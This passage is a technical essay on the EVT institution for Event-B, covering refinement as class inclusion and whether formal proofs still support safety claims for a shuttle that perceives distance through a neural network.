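A signature in EVT is a tuple ⟨S, Ω, Π, E, V⟩. The sorts in S are types of value, here the natural numbers. Ω contains the operations, including constants such as cap, and Π contains the predicates, such as ≤. These three form an ordinary first-order signature. EVT adds the event names E, including Init for the initialisation, and the variables V. Each event also has a status, which determines whether it must decrease the variant (convergent), must not increase it (anticipated) or has neither requirement (ordinary). A signature morphism must map Init to Init and may make an event's status stricter but not weaker.

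A sentence pairs an event name with a first-order formula about the values before and after the event, with a prime on the values after. The sentences for m0 are:

```
⟨Init,    n′ = 0⟩
⟨ML_out,  n < cap  ∧  n′ = n + 1⟩
⟨ML_in,   n > 0  ∧  n′ = n − 1⟩
⟨e,       n ≤ cap  ∧  n′ ≤ cap⟩     for each event e
```

The guard and the action of an event become one formula. If the event has parameters, the formula begins with an existential quantifier over them. An invariant becomes one sentence per event. The sentence for Init has only the half about n′, since there is no earlier state.

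A structure is a triple ⟨A, L, R⟩. A is an algebra, meaning a first-order structure that interprets the sorts, operations and predicates. L is the set of possible states after initialisation and is never empty. For every other event e, R.e is a set of pairs of states, each a possible step from before the event to after it. One structure for m0 is:

```
A          the natural numbers, with cap = 2
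L          { 0 }
R.ML_out   { 0 → 1,  1 → 2 }
R.ML_in    { 1 → 0,  2 → 1 }
```

A structure satisfies a sentence if the formula is true of every step of the event that the sentence names:

⟨A, L, R⟩ ⊨ ⟨e, φ(x, x′)⟩ ⟺ for every ⟨s, s′⟩ in R.e, A^(s,s′) ⊨ φ(x, x′).

Here A^(s,s′) is A with the variables added as constants, whose values come from the two states. For the step 0 → 1 of ML_out, n is 0 and n′ is 1, so the formula becomes 0 < 2 ∧ 1 = 0 + 1, which is true. Sentences about Init work the same way, with L in place of R.e.

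The definition covers only the steps in R.e, so a structure can leave steps out. If R.ML_out and R.ML_in are both empty, the structure satisfies every sentence of m0, even though no car ever crosses. EVT therefore limits what may happen but requires nothing to happen except initialisation, much as M0 allowed a shuttle that never moved.

### Invariants as restrictions

Proof obligations require an invariant to be proved, whereas in EVT the invariant sentence is a condition that structures have to meet. Farrell and colleagues deliberately join its two halves, before and after the event, with "and" rather than "if … then". They argue that an event can only have occurred from a state where the invariant was true, and a conditional would admit steps that start from a state where it was false.

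This choice affects how mistakes show up. If an engineer writes n ≤ cap instead of n < cap as the guard of ML_out, the invariant-preservation obligation fails because the event lets a car enter a full island. In EVT, the faulty machine has the same structures as the correct one, because its event sentence permits the step from cap to cap + 1 but the invariant sentence rules it out. The engineer still has to check the original proof obligation to find the mistake. EVT can express that obligation, but checking that a structure satisfies all the sentences does not discharge it.

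EVT also has no frame condition, a rule that variables keep their values unless an action changes them. In M0, the shuttle's *halt* has no guard and assigns nothing, so only the invariant restricts it, and a structure may contain a *halt* step from 40 metres to 1. Farrell and colleagues left the rule out because it can cause contradictions when an engineer combines two descriptions of one event and one changes a variable that the other doesn't mention. As far as they could tell, the informal semantics of Event-B does not need the rule, but the refinement argument for M1 did, since *sense* refines skip only if d stays the same. An engineer can put the rule back by adding equations such as d′ = d once the descriptions are complete.

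### Why the satisfaction condition holds

The next machine for the bridge replaces n with three counters. Counter a is the number of cars on the bridge heading for the island, b is the number on the island, and c is the number on the bridge heading back.

```
machine m1 refines m0
  variables          a, b, c, natural numbers
  gluing invariant   n = a + b + c
  invariant          a = 0  or  c = 0
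  initialisation     a := 0,  b := 0,  c := 0
  event ML_out       when  a + b < cap  and  c = 0
                     then  a := a + 1
  event IL_in        when  a > 0
                     then  a := a − 1,  b := b + 1
  event IL_out       when  b > 0  and  a = 0
                     then  b := b − 1,  c := c + 1
  event ML_in        when  c > 0
                     then  c := c − 1
```

The second invariant prevents traffic in both directions at once. In EVT, the signature of m1 contains the signature of m0, including n, so the morphism σ maps each symbol of m0 to itself.

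Let M be a structure for m1 with cap = 2. One of its ML_out steps might go from n = 1, a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 to n = 2, a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. In the reduct M|σ, that step goes from n = 1 to n = 2, since m0 has no names for a, b and c. By the theorem, M|σ satisfies ⟨ML_out, n < cap ∧ n′ = n + 1⟩ exactly when M does.

Expanding the definition of satisfaction turns each side into the claim that a formula is true of every ML_out step, in M on one side and in M|σ on the other. The steps in the reduct M|σ are the steps in M with the extra variables a, b and c removed, so we can compare them one at a time. For a single step, n and n′ are constants in a first-order structure. The formula mentions no other variables, and removing a, b and c doesn't change the values of n and n′, so the claim follows from the satisfaction condition for first-order logic, a known result. The same argument works for renaming,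 and for Init with states in L instead of steps.

Farrell and colleagues gave this argument in a few lines. Reynolds worked out the details in the proof assistant Coq in *Machine-Assisted Proofs for Institutions* (2023), starting with the satisfaction condition for first-order logic, which apparently had not been machine-checked before. The proof's main lemma is that a translated term has the same value in the larger structure as the original term has in the reduct. For the terms gap and d above, that value was 34.

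Reynolds then treated a simplified core of EVT called ACT, which has no event names and whose structures contain just one pair of states. The key lemma shows that adding the variables' values to a structure and then taking the reduct gives the same result as doing the two in the opposite order, a step that the paper proof skips. A separate development encoded the full EVT.

When Reynolds tried other candidate institutions in the same framework, it quickly exposed faults in most of them, so the satisfaction condition is a meaningful test. Reynolds also warns against relying too much on the checker, because a person still has to judge whether the definitions in Coq match the mathematics they represent.

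### Refinement as inclusion

The structures that satisfy a specification SP form a class, Mod(SP). If an abstract specification SP_A and a concrete one SP_C share a signature, then SP_C refines SP_A when

Mod(SP_C) ⊆ Mod(SP_A).

Suppose an engineer strengthens the guard of ML_out in m0 to n < cap − 1, keeping one place free. Every structure that satisfies the stricter sentence also satisfies the original one, so the new machine refines m0. This inclusion covers the proof obligations for guard strengthening and simulation together, because guard and action are one formula.

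When the signatures differ, as with m0 and m1, the structures are not directly comparable. The definition therefore requires the reduct M|σ to belong to Mod(SP_A) for every M in Mod(SP_C). For the bridge, this means removing a, b, c and the two island events from each structure of m1 and checking that the result satisfies m0.

The satisfaction condition lets a property carry over from the abstract specification to the concrete one. Suppose every structure of m0 satisfies a sentence ψ, and let M be any structure of m1. By refinement, M|σ is a structure of m0, so it satisfies ψ. By the satisfaction condition, M then satisfies σ(ψ). Any property of ML_out that holds in every structure of m0 therefore also holds in every structure of m1.

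Class inclusion guarantees nothing about events that m0 lacks, because the reduct removes them before the comparison. Event-B requires new events to leave the abstract variables unchanged, but class inclusion does not. The sentence for IL_in fixes a′ and b′ but not c′ or n′. With cap = 2, a structure for m1 may therefore contain an IL_in step from n = 1, a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 to n = 2, a = 0, b = 1, c = 1. One car reaches the island, and a second appears on the bridge from nowhere. Both invariants hold, and the reduct still satisfies m0. To enforce the Event-B rule here, the engineer has to add the sentence ⟨IL_in, n′ = n⟩.

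Inclusion also holds trivially when the concrete specification has no structures, because the empty class is part of every class. This is how the axiom trap appears in EVT. If a machine's context has contradictory axioms, no algebra A can satisfy them, so the machine refines anything.

The third bridge machine, m2, adds traffic lights and splits the event ML_out in two. ML_out1 applies while places remain after the car has left, and ML_out2 applies when the car takes the last place, turning the light red. A signature morphism maps each event name to a single event, so Farrell and colleagues declare two refinements from m1 to m2, one mapping ML_out to ML_out1 and the other to ML_out2. In their earlier traffic-light example, the refinement also changes the data, replacing the values true and false with green and red.

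### Building specifications from parts

Goguen and Burstall's theory provides operators for assembling specifications, and they work in any institution with suitable properties. Four of them matter for Event-B.

| Operator | What it does | Structures of the result |
|---|---|---|
| SP with σ | renames symbols or adds new ones | those whose reduct along σ satisfies SP |
| SP₁ and SP₂ | joins two specifications | those whose reducts satisfy both |
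| SP then … | adds symbols and sentences to SP | those that satisfy the additions and whose reduct satisfies SP |
| SP hide via σ | restricts SP to a smaller vocabulary | the reducts of SP's structures |

The last operator gives another way to state refinement between m0 and m1, by hiding every name in m1 that is not in m0's signature and comparing the two specifications over that signature.

In the bridge example, the operators let an engineer write the common core of the events ML_out and IL_out once, instead of twice as in Event-B itself. In both events, a car may drive onto the bridge only if nobody is coming the other way. Farrell and colleagues write this core as an event *out* that increases v2 when v1 is 0. Renaming v1 to c and v2 to a gives the core of ML_out, and renaming v1 to a and v2 to c gives the core of IL_out. "And" joins the two copies, and "then" adds what is particular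 to each, such as the limit on the number of cars.

For "and" to work properly, two structures that agree on their shared vocabulary must have a common extension. Farrell and colleagues prove that EVT has this property, known as weak amalgamation ("weak" because there may be more than one extension). They also use the operators to reproduce what several Rodin plugins do. One plugin lets an engineer reuse a machine with different sets and constants but cannot replace built-in sets such as the integers, whereas the operators can replace any sort.

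Contexts have no events or variables, so they are handled by an institution comorphism, which embeds one institution in another while preserving satisfaction. This one adds the event Init and an empty set of variables to a first-order signature. It attaches an axiom such as cap > 0 to every event. To turn an EVT structure back into a first-order one, it keeps A and discards the rest. In the 2017 version, Farrell and colleagues attached axioms to Init alone. That is enough to make cap > 0 true in A, because L is never empty, so the sentence about Init always has a state to apply to.

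### What the translator does to a failed obligation

Farrell and colleagues also wrote a translator, EB2EVT, which converts Rodin's machine files into EVT specifications. Its output notation is close to that of Hets, a tool set for specifications that mix several logics. They wrote it in Haskell so that the code would closely follow their mathematical definitions, and tried it on the bridge example. In 2017, Hets could parse, check and combine EVT specifications but could not yet be used to verify them, because Farrell and colleagues had not yet connected EVT to provers such as Isabelle.

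The translation defines m1 as m0 and its context, followed by "then" and the new material. When both machines describe an event with the same name, the translation joins their formulas with "and". This matches Event-B's rule that an event extending another includes the original's guards and actions. Every structure of the translated m1 therefore satisfies the sentences of m0, so the inclusion that defines refinement cannot fail.

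Suppose the engineer forgets the guard a + b < cap in m1's ML_out. In Rodin, the guard-strengthening obligation fails, because c = 0 alone doesn't imply n < cap. In the translation, the sentence from m0 still requires n < cap, which is equivalent to the missing guard when n = a + b + c and c = 0, so the class of structures is the same as if the guard were there. But software written from m1's own guards would let a third car onto a bridge with room for two. For the same reason, translating M2 would keep only the *sense* steps in which the network is right.

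The translation is therefore useful for organising specifications and moving them between tools, but it does not replace Rodin's proof obligations. Class inclusion is a real test only if the concrete specification does not import the abstract one.

### Single steps and whole runs

EVT sentences describe one step at a time, so they cannot express that something eventually happens. For the shuttle, "the vehicle eventually comes within ten metres of the obstacle" is a property of a whole run. Reynolds doubts that EVT can be combined directly with linear temporal logic, the usual language for such properties, because a pair of states contains too little information to determine whether a temporal formula is true.

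Reynolds therefore defined another institution, MacEVT, in which a sentence is a whole machine and a structure contains an execution trace, the sequence of events and states in one run. Temporal logic also describes traces, so it can be combined with MacEVT. An engineer can then require that an acknowledgement eventually follow every request, for example. An ordinary invariant becomes a temporal formula meaning that a condition is true at every moment. Reynolds proved the satisfaction conditions for MacEVT and for the temporal logic in Coq, using finite traces.

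### The same truth in another vocabulary

The satisfaction condition in both EVT and MacEVT relates two descriptions of one structure. Farrell and colleagues quote the theory's guiding maxim, "Truth is invariant under change of notation". A signature morphism maps names to names, and the condition holds whatever those names are supposed to mean. In the first example, σ mapped gap to the true distance d. It could equally have mapped gap to the reading e. The sentence gap ≥ 1 would then have become e ≥ 1, and the mapping would still have preserved its truth, but the sentence would have been about a number in the computer's memory.

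Moving from a specification to a physical system is different, because a real bridge is not a mathematical structure. Someone has to describe what happens on it as states and steps, and then establish that this description belongs to the class of structures that m2 defines. Suppose two cars are on a bridge with a limit of two, and a third driver ignores the red light. The number of cars goes from 2 to 3, a step that no structure of m2 with cap = 2 contains. The satisfaction condition still holds for all those structures, but none of them describes what happened on the bridge.

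Engineers can make such a step unlikely with barriers, cameras and fines, and collect evidence on how often drivers obey the lights. For the shuttle, the corresponding evidence would have to show that every reading taken on the road belongs to a *sense* step that M1 allows, with e′ equal to d.

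## Does satisfaction preservation still support a safety claim about the deployed system?

The satisfaction condition still holds when a network supplies the shuttle's reading, but it is not enough to show that the shuttle is safe. A safety argument also needs the premise that the deployed shuttle satisfies the specification, and a single wrong reading makes that premise false.

Stating the premise requires a structure that describes the vehicle. A hypothetical observer who always knows the true distance could list, for each event, every step the shuttle could take in service, with the values of d, e and ph before and after. Together with the possible initial states and ordinary arithmetic, these lists form an EVT structure, D. Nobody could compile D in practice, but imagining it separates what has to be true of the vehicle from how anyone would find out.

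### The argument and its premises

Let σ be the inclusion of M0's signature in M1's, and let ψ be the sentence ⟨advance, d′ ≥ 1⟩, which means that the shuttle is still at least one metre from the obstacle after every advance. The argument has three premises, which it helps to name:

```
fit          D satisfies M1
inclusion    if a structure M satisfies M1, then M|σ satisfies M0
safety       every structure that satisfies M0 satisfies ψ

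conclusion   D satisfies σ(ψ)
```

The reduct D|σ satisfies M0 by fit and inclusion, and it also satisfies ψ by safety. The satisfaction condition, used only in this step, then carries the result from D|σ back to D. Without it, the argument would establish a fact only about a list of distances, not about the full description with its readings and phases.

Inclusion and safety follow by mathematics alone from the earlier proofs about M0 and M1, provided that M1 keeps M0's invariant and includes equations such as d′ = d for variables that an event does not change.

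Fit is a claim about one particular vehicle. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a working paper, makes a similar division when it uses institutions to apply existing theorems to AI agents. The proof of a theorem stays outside the institution, and the theorem applies to an agent only once someone has supplied a structure that interprets the theorem's vocabulary for that agent, as D does for the shuttle.

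### One wrong reading

Suppose the shuttle reads 20 metres correctly and advances to 10. There the network returns 15. D then contains these two steps:

```
sense      d = 10, e = 20, ph = sense   →   d = 10, e = 15, ph = act
advance    d = 10, e = 15, ph = act     →   d = 0,  e = 15, ph = sense
```

In the reduct D|σ, which keeps only the distance, the *advance* step goes from 10 to 0.

| Condition | Where it applies | True? |
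|---|---|---|
| *sense* in M1: e′ = d | D | no, 15 ≠ 10 |
| gluing invariant before *advance*: e = d | D | no, 15 ≠ 10 |
| *advance* in M1: e > 10 and d′ = d − 10 | D | yes |
| *advance* in M0: d > 10 | D\|σ | no, d is exactly 10 |
| translated safety sentence: d′ ≥ 1 | D | no, d′ = 0 |
| original safety sentence: d′ ≥ 1 | D\|σ | no, d′ = 0 |

The software carried out *advance* exactly as M1 describes. The fault is in the *sense* step, where M1 requires a reading of 10. D therefore does not satisfy M1, so fit is false. Inclusion, safety and every theorem about M1 remain true.

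The last two rows agree, as the satisfaction condition requires. The condition preserves falsehood as well as truth, so it holds for this shuttle even though the shuttle has hit the obstacle. This can help an accident investigator who has a log of distances but no readings. The investigator has only the reduct, but can still conclude from d′ = 0 that the full structure violates the safety sentence.

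### Refinement by construction

An engineer might try to repair the argument by defining M2, the machine with the network, as an extension of M1 using the operator "then". Every structure of "M1 then …" has a reduct that satisfies M1, so inclusion needs no proof, whatever M2 adds.

The cost appears in the event *sense*, which now has a sentence from each machine. Leaving out the phases, they are:

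```
⟨sense,  e′ = d⟩                  from M1
⟨sense,  ∃img · e′ = f(img)⟩      added by M2
```

Suppose the camera can take two images, p and q, at 10 metres, and the network returns 10 for p and 15 for q. The step that sets e to 10 satisfies both sentences. The step that sets e to 15 satisfies only the sentence with f, so no structure of M2 can contain it. The real shuttle can take either step, so D is not a structure of M2. Deleting the wrong reading and the advance that follows it from D would produce a safe structure that satisfies M2, but it would describe a shuttle whose network never makes this mistake.

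The surviving step is also weaker evidence than it looks. Because img is a parameter, the sentence only requires that the network return 10 for some image, which could be a photograph of a different street.

Joining M1 to a separate specification of the network with "and" has the same effect. The engineer could instead write M2 independently, with its own event sentences but without M1's sentences or gluing invariant. D satisfies this version because f returns 15 for q. D is then a counterexample to inclusion, because it contains a *sense* step from d = 10 to e′ = 15, which M1 does not allow.

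| How the engineer writes M2 | Fit: D satisfies M2 | Inclusion: M2's structures reduce to M1's |
|---|---|---|
| on top of M1 | false | true by construction |
| independently of M1 | true | false |

No other wording would make both true. If D satisfied a specification whose structures all reduced to structures of M1, then D's reduct would satisfy M1, so every reading in D would equal the true distance, which a single wrong reading rules out.

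Building M2 on top of M1 also makes the argument circular. EVT treats an invariant as a sentence that structures must satisfy, so M2 inherits ⟨advance, d ≥ 1 ∧ d′ ≥ 1⟩ from M0. Showing that M2 fits the vehicle would then require checking that advancing never brings the vehicle into contact with the obstacle, which is the conclusion the argument is meant to establish. Rodin's invariant-preservation obligation avoids this circularity because it requires a proof of d′ ≥ 1 from the guard and the action. An inspector then has to check only that the shuttle follows the guard and the action and that its readings are correct.

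### Events with no steps

Suppose the network returns 0 for every image. In the version of M2 built on M1, e′ must then equal both d and 0, but the invariant requires d to be at least 1. No *sense* step can meet these conditions, so the list of *sense* steps must be empty. Farrell and colleagues allow an empty list for every event except initialisation.

As in the bridge example, an empty list satisfies every sentence about its event, so ⟨sense, e′ = d⟩ and ⟨sense, e′ ≠ d⟩ are both true. M2 has many structures, whereas contradictory axioms would have none, but the shuttle takes no readings in any of them. The real shuttle does take readings, such as 0 at 34 metres, so it is again outside the class.

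Rodin's obligations expose the problem because they start from what the concrete event can do. *Towards a Formalism-Based Toolkit for Automotive Applications* (2013) describes Event-B refinement as forward simulation, in which each concrete step needs a matching abstract step. M1 has no step that matches a reading of 15 at 10 metres, so the simulation obligation fails. In the EVT version built with "then", the concrete step disappears before anyone compares the two machines.

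Combining the two requirements in a single Event-B action would not hide the problem from Rodin either. The engineer could write

e :| e′ = d ∧ e′ = f(img),

which lets e take any value that makes the formula true. For a nondeterministic assignment like this, as *Comparing EventB, {log} and Why3 Models of Sparse Sets* (2023) explains, Event-B generates a feasibility obligation. Here its goal is

∃e′ · e′ = d ∧ e′ = f(img),

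which is equivalent to f(img) = d. No number equals both 10 and 15, so the obligation fails for q. In EVT the same formula just removes a step.

Feasibility becomes provable if the engineer moves f(img) = d into the guard of *sense*, but the shuttle's software cannot test such a guard.

### The network as a function or as a list of steps

M2 places the network in the algebra of an EVT structure, where f has a fixed value for each image, including images the camera will never take. This suits questions about the network itself. The engineer can leave f unspecified, so that M2 covers every possible network, or use axioms to fix the weights.

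Neither choice connects f to the true distance. If the engineer adds f and its axioms but no sentence linking f to *sense*, a structure can have f(q) = 15 and still contain only accurate *sense* steps. f does not appear in M1's sentences, so they are compatible with any network, however inaccurate.

The alternative is to leave out f and the images and describe the network only by its effect on the *sense* steps. A step from d = 10 to e′ = 15 then records the combined result of the street, the camera and the network. In terms of the relation cam, which pairs each distance with the images a camera could take there, the two descriptions are related as follows:

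a *sense* step can go from d to e′ ⟺ there is an image img with (d, img) ∈ cam and e′ = f(img).

The engineer has an exact definition of f but not of cam, and the steps depend on both.

Whether a shuttle satisfies M1 depends on cam as well as f. Suppose two towns, Northtown and Southtown, run shuttles with the same network, so f is identical in both, and f(q) = 15. In Northtown all the obstacles are large boxes, and image q arises only at 15 metres. The reading is therefore correct, and the shuttle advances to 5 metres from the box. In Southtown the boxes have the same design but are smaller, so q arises at 10 metres, and the shuttle drives into the box. If all other readings are correct, Northtown's shuttle satisfies M1 and Southtown's does not.

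Suppose engineers measure the true distance independently during a test drive and record 10,000 readings, all correct. Treated as a structure, the log satisfies ⟨sense, e′ = d⟩, so the safety argument holds for it. But the argument shows only that none of the recorded advances reached an obstacle, which the engineers presumably already knew. D contains these steps and many more. Adding steps to a structure can make a true sentence false, though deleting them cannot, so D may not satisfy the sentence even though the log does.

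### Could satisfaction come in degrees?

Fit requires every reading to be exactly right, which seems too strict. One could replace true and false with degrees of truth, so that a reading of 11 metres counts as nearly correct when the distance is 10. Institutions for such logics exist. *Bisimilarity and refinement for hybrid(ised) logics* (2013) defines a many-valued institution in which each sentence consists of a formula and the minimum truth value it must reach. Standard fuzzy logic, with truth values from 0 to 1, is a special case. *Dual Logic Concepts based on Mathematical Morphology in Stratified Institutions* (2017) adds fuzzy truth values to a broad family of institutions and proves that the results are still institutions, provided that a change of signature leaves truth values unchanged. *Topological systems as a framework for institutions* (2018) develops a more general setting in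 which truth values can come from other ordered sets.

Using degrees of truth does not make the argument valid, because a small error in the reading can cause a collision. Suppose the truth value of e′ = d falls by 0.1 for each metre of error, down to a minimum of 0. A reading of 11 at 10 metres scores 0.9. The reading exceeds 10, so *advance* occurs and d becomes 0. If d′ ≥ 1 uses the same scale, it also scores 0.9, because 0 is one metre below the required minimum. A graded satisfaction condition would correctly give 0.9 in both D and its reduct, even though the shuttle had hit the obstacle.

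Suppose instead that the safety sentence stays strict, scoring 1 or 0. In standard fuzzy logic, an implication from a statement with value x to one with value y has the value

min(1, 1 − x + y).

If the reading of 11 is the worst error in D, fit scores about 0.9 and safety scores 0, so the implication from fit to safety scores only 0.1. In ordinary logic this implication was a theorem, and it was true of this shuttle because fit was false. The proof for M1 therefore does not carry over to the graded logic. The engineer would need a new proof for a machine that tolerates an error of one metre, with a different guard for *advance*.

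Graded logics also have to combine the scores of many cases into one. Schellhorn and Mossakowski (2026), in *NeSyCat*, give a common semantics for several neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logic. One of them, Logic Tensor Networks, scores "for all" by a formula with an adjustable strictness p. For n cases with truth values v₁ to vₙ, the score is

1 − ( ((1 − v₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − vₙ)ᵖ) / n )^(1/p).

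With p = 1 this is just the average. As p grows, the score approaches that of the worst case. Suppose the network is right on 999 of 1,000 images and completely wrong on one:

| Strictness p | Score for "every reading is correct" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.968 |
| 10 | 0.499 |
| 100 | 0.067 |
| no limit | 0 |

A low p helps in training because the score improves smoothly as the network does. Schellhorn and Mossakowski note that developers typically raise p as training goes on. For a safety claim, only the last row has the meaning of the original sentence. In that row, a single completely wrong reading brings the score to 0, just as it makes the sentence false in ordinary logic.

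### Could satisfaction be probabilistic?

*NeSyCat* also covers probabilistic logics. Its signatures list "computational" functions, which a network can implement, separately from ordinary ones such as addition. In the probabilistic case, a computational function returns a probability for each possible output. The value of a formula about the output is its average truth value across the possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities.

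Suppose the network is given an image taken at 10 metres and assigns a probability of 0.9 to a distance of 10 metres and 0.1 to 15 metres. The formula "the reading is at most 10" then has the value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. These probabilities are the network's own output, so a badly trained network could assign 0.99 to the wrong distance every time, and the formula could have a high value even though the distance is wrong.

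The formula can compare a network's output with the truth only if the true values come from another source. In Schellhorn and Mossakowski's main example, a network classifies two images of handwritten digits, and the formula checks whether the digits add up to the sum recorded in the data set. For the shuttle, the equivalent would be a set of images labelled with measured distances. The formula's value would then measure the network's performance on those images. It would not establish anything with certainty about other images, and what anyone can infer about those depends on how the engineers collected the data, not on the logic.

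A translation between semantics can also remove an unsafe case. Schellhorn and Mossakowski define one that keeps only the most probable answer, or all tied answers. For the shuttle's image it keeps 10 and drops 15, so the value of "the reading is at most 10" rises from 0.9 to 1. Their general definition of a translation maps interpretations in one framework to those in another without requiring truth values to stay the same. If the deployed software always uses the most probable answer, this translation describes it correctly for that image. If the software picks an answer at random according to the probabilities, the translation removes a reading that would cause a collision.

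### Could the network have its own institution?

Another reply keeps ordinary truth values but gives the network its own logic, linked to EVT by a comorphism, which is close to what institutions are for. Farrell, Monahan and Power's *A Logical Framework for Integrating Software Models via Refinement* describes the ideal as a "theory supermarket", where developers pick suitable theories and trust that they will work together. Farrell's *Event-B in the Institutional Framework* (2017) provides a precedent for Event-B by defining a comorphism to EVT from an institution for UML state machines, which are diagrams of a system's states and the transitions between them. Its worked example is a cash machine.

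A UML diagram of a cash machine and an Event-B machine both describe states and transitions, so the translation can match those of one to those of the other. Published institutions for learned systems mostly describe other things. *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors* (2014) defines an institution for conceptors, which are matrices that steer the activity of a recurrent neural network towards learned patterns. Its sentences are about conceptors and the operations that combine them. *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) uses institutions to define what counts as an explanation of an AI system. Neither covers an Event-B machine that senses the world through a trained network, and no other published institution appears to.

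An engineer could define one. Call it NET. Its structures would be networks, and its sentences would be statements such as "f(q) = 15" or "f(img) is below 11 for every image close to p". A comorphism ρ to EVT would translate each sentence ψ into an Event-B axiom ρ(ψ). In the other direction, it would extract the network N from an Event-B structure D by dropping everything except f. The comorphism has its own satisfaction condition:

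N ⊨ ψ ⟺ D ⊨ ρ(ψ).

A specialised verifier could prove a fact about the network in NET, and the engineer could then use that fact as an axiom in Event-B without the risk that it is false of the network.

But the same condition shows that no collection of facts from NET can prove the shuttle safe. The structures for Northtown and Southtown contain the same network N. By the satisfaction condition, a translated sentence is true in either town exactly when the original is true of N. The two towns therefore satisfy the same translated sentences, even if NET can express everything about the network. Since only Northtown's shuttle is safe, those sentences cannot imply safety.

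To distinguish the towns, NET would need sentences about which images arise at which distances. Its structures would then have to include the relation cam as well as the network. The engineer could write an axiom that q never arises at 10 metres and use it to prove the shuttle safe. The proof would apply in Northtown but not in Southtown, and someone would have to look at the boxes to know which town the shuttle was in.

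## Can the specification be weakened until the network satisfies it?

M1 requires every reading to equal the true distance, so the shuttle does not satisfy M1 if even one reading is wrong. An engineer can drop this requirement and instead allow readings that are somewhat too high, with the shuttle stopping correspondingly earlier. An imperfect network may then satisfy the specification, and the shuttle may still be safe.

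### A machine that tolerates four metres

In machine M3, the reading can be any whole number from 0 to four metres more than the true distance, so *advance* requires a reading above 14 instead of above 10.

```
machine M3 refines M0
  variables          d, e, ph
  gluing invariant   ph = act  ⇒  e ≤ d + 4
  initialisation     d as in M0;  e any whole number;  ph := sense
  event sense        when  ph = sense
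                     then  e :∈ 0 .. d + 4,  ph := act
  event advance      when  ph = act  and  e > 14
                     then  d := d − 10,  ph := sense
  event halt         when  ph = act  and  e ≤ 14
                     then  ph := sense
```

M3 refines M0 directly, without going through M1. The guard-strengthening obligation for *advance* is

d ≥ 1, ph = act ⇒ e ≤ d + 4, ph = act, e > 14 ⊢ d > 10.

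In the act phase, d is at least e − 4, and e − 4 is more than 10, so the goal follows. The other obligations also hold. The range 0 .. d + 4 is never empty, so *sense* is feasible, and any number it picks satisfies the gluing invariant. The other two events return to the sense phase, where the gluing invariant imposes no constraint. Only *advance* changes d, and it does so exactly as in M0. M3 therefore inherits the invariant d ≥ 1.

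The threshold has to rise by the full tolerance, as it did with the two-metre tolerance earlier, so a tolerance of k metres needs the guard e > 10 + k. The engineer can declare k as a constant in the context and prove the machine safe for every value of k at once.

M3 does not refine M1. At 34 metres M3 allows a reading of 38, whereas M1 allows only 34, so simulation fails for *sense*. Renaming M3's reading so that the two machines no longer share the variable would not be enough, because at 14 metres with a correct reading M3 halts, but M1's *halt* requires a reading of at most 10. The engineer therefore has to prove safety again from M0. For the shuttle this takes one line of arithmetic, but in a long development the engineer would also have to revisit every later refinement whose proofs use e = d.

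### What the tolerance costs

If the shuttle starts at 94 metres and every reading is exact, M1 stops it at 4 metres and M3 stops it at 14. M3 stops it there because a reading of 14 could mean a true distance of 10, from which another advance would end in a collision.

| Start | M1 | M3, exact readings | M3, readings 4 m too high | M3, readings 20 m too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 m | 4 m | 14 m | 4 m | 34 m |
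| 95 m | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m | 25 m |
| 100 m | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | 30 m |

With exact readings, the shuttle loses a ten-metre step when the starting distance ends in 1, 2, 3 or 4, and nothing otherwise. The average loss over all ten final digits is four metres, the same as the tolerance.

M3 allows readings as low as 0 at any distance, so the network that always reports 0 satisfies it. The earlier remedy, giving M0's *halt* the guard d ≤ 10, would exclude M3 as well, because M3 can halt at 14 metres. A workable compromise is to require readings within four metres of the true distance in both directions and let M0 halt at any distance up to 18 metres. A reading of at most 14 then implies a distance of at most 18, so *halt* satisfies guard strengthening too.

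### What the network still has to satisfy

The real shuttle fits M3 only if its network f satisfies

f(i) ≤ x + 4 for every image i that shows distance x.

The event *sense* also rules out negative readings, but the software can replace those with 0. In the inequality, "shows" refers to the relation cam between distances and images, which is still undefined. Even a tool that could check f on every possible input would still need to know which distances each input shows.

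The one-sided contract avoids the contradiction that a two-sided axiom creates when the same image can show an obstacle at either 8 or 20 metres. For such an image, M3's condition only requires f(i) to be at most 12, four metres more than the smallest distance the image can show. Such a condition can always be satisfied, because a function that always returns 0 satisfies it. The drawback is that the shuttle may read 12 and stop when the obstacle is 20 metres away.

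Southtown's shuttle still fails. Its network returns 15 for an image that shows 10 metres, one metre more than M3 allows, and because 15 is above 14, the shuttle drives into the box. A tolerance of five metres would cover this image, but another image might need six. Weakening the specification has made it easier to achieve fit, the premise that the deployed shuttle satisfies its specification. But fit still depends on the streets as well as the network, and it must hold for every image, so a network that meets the bound only 99.9 per cent of the time does not satisfy M3.

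### Deriving the margin automatically

*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) describes a Rodin plug-in that automates this kind of repair. The developer supplies a machine already proved safe assuming perfect perception, and an uncertainty specification ε. For each perceived state ŝ, ε(ŝ) is the set of states the system could truly be in. The machine must separate the controller's events from those of the physical process it controls, and exactly one controller event must be possible in each state.

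The plug-in first duplicates the state, giving the machine a true state and a perceived one. Controller guards use the perceived state, while actions change the true state, which the safety invariant describes. The controller perceives the world again after every action, so errors do not build up, but the new machine may still be unsafe.

Kobayashi and colleagues use the example of a pool that should be between 30°C and 40°C after each of the controller's turns. The controller heats the water below 30, cools it above 40, and otherwise makes only changes that keep it in range. Suppose the sensor can be wrong by three degrees and shows 29 when the water is at 32. The controller may then heat the pool by 11 degrees, which would bring water at 29 to 40 but brings this water to 43.

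A reading of 29 could mean the pool is anywhere from 26 to 32 degrees, so it doesn't determine whether the controller should heat the pool or keep it in range. The plug-in creates a new event for each such ambiguous case and offers two ways to choose the action. One, action-preserving robustification, allows only changes that all the candidate events would allow. At a reading of 29, these are increases of 4 to 8 degrees, which would bring a pool at 26 to at least 30 and one at 32 to at most 40.

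If the candidate events have no action in common, the plug-in tries action-repurposing robustification. It uses one candidate's action for the whole ambiguous case, even in states where the original machine would have acted differently. This works if, for every perceived state ŝ, there is a candidate event i with a parameter p such that

Aᵢ(s, p) ⊆ I for every s in ε(ŝ),

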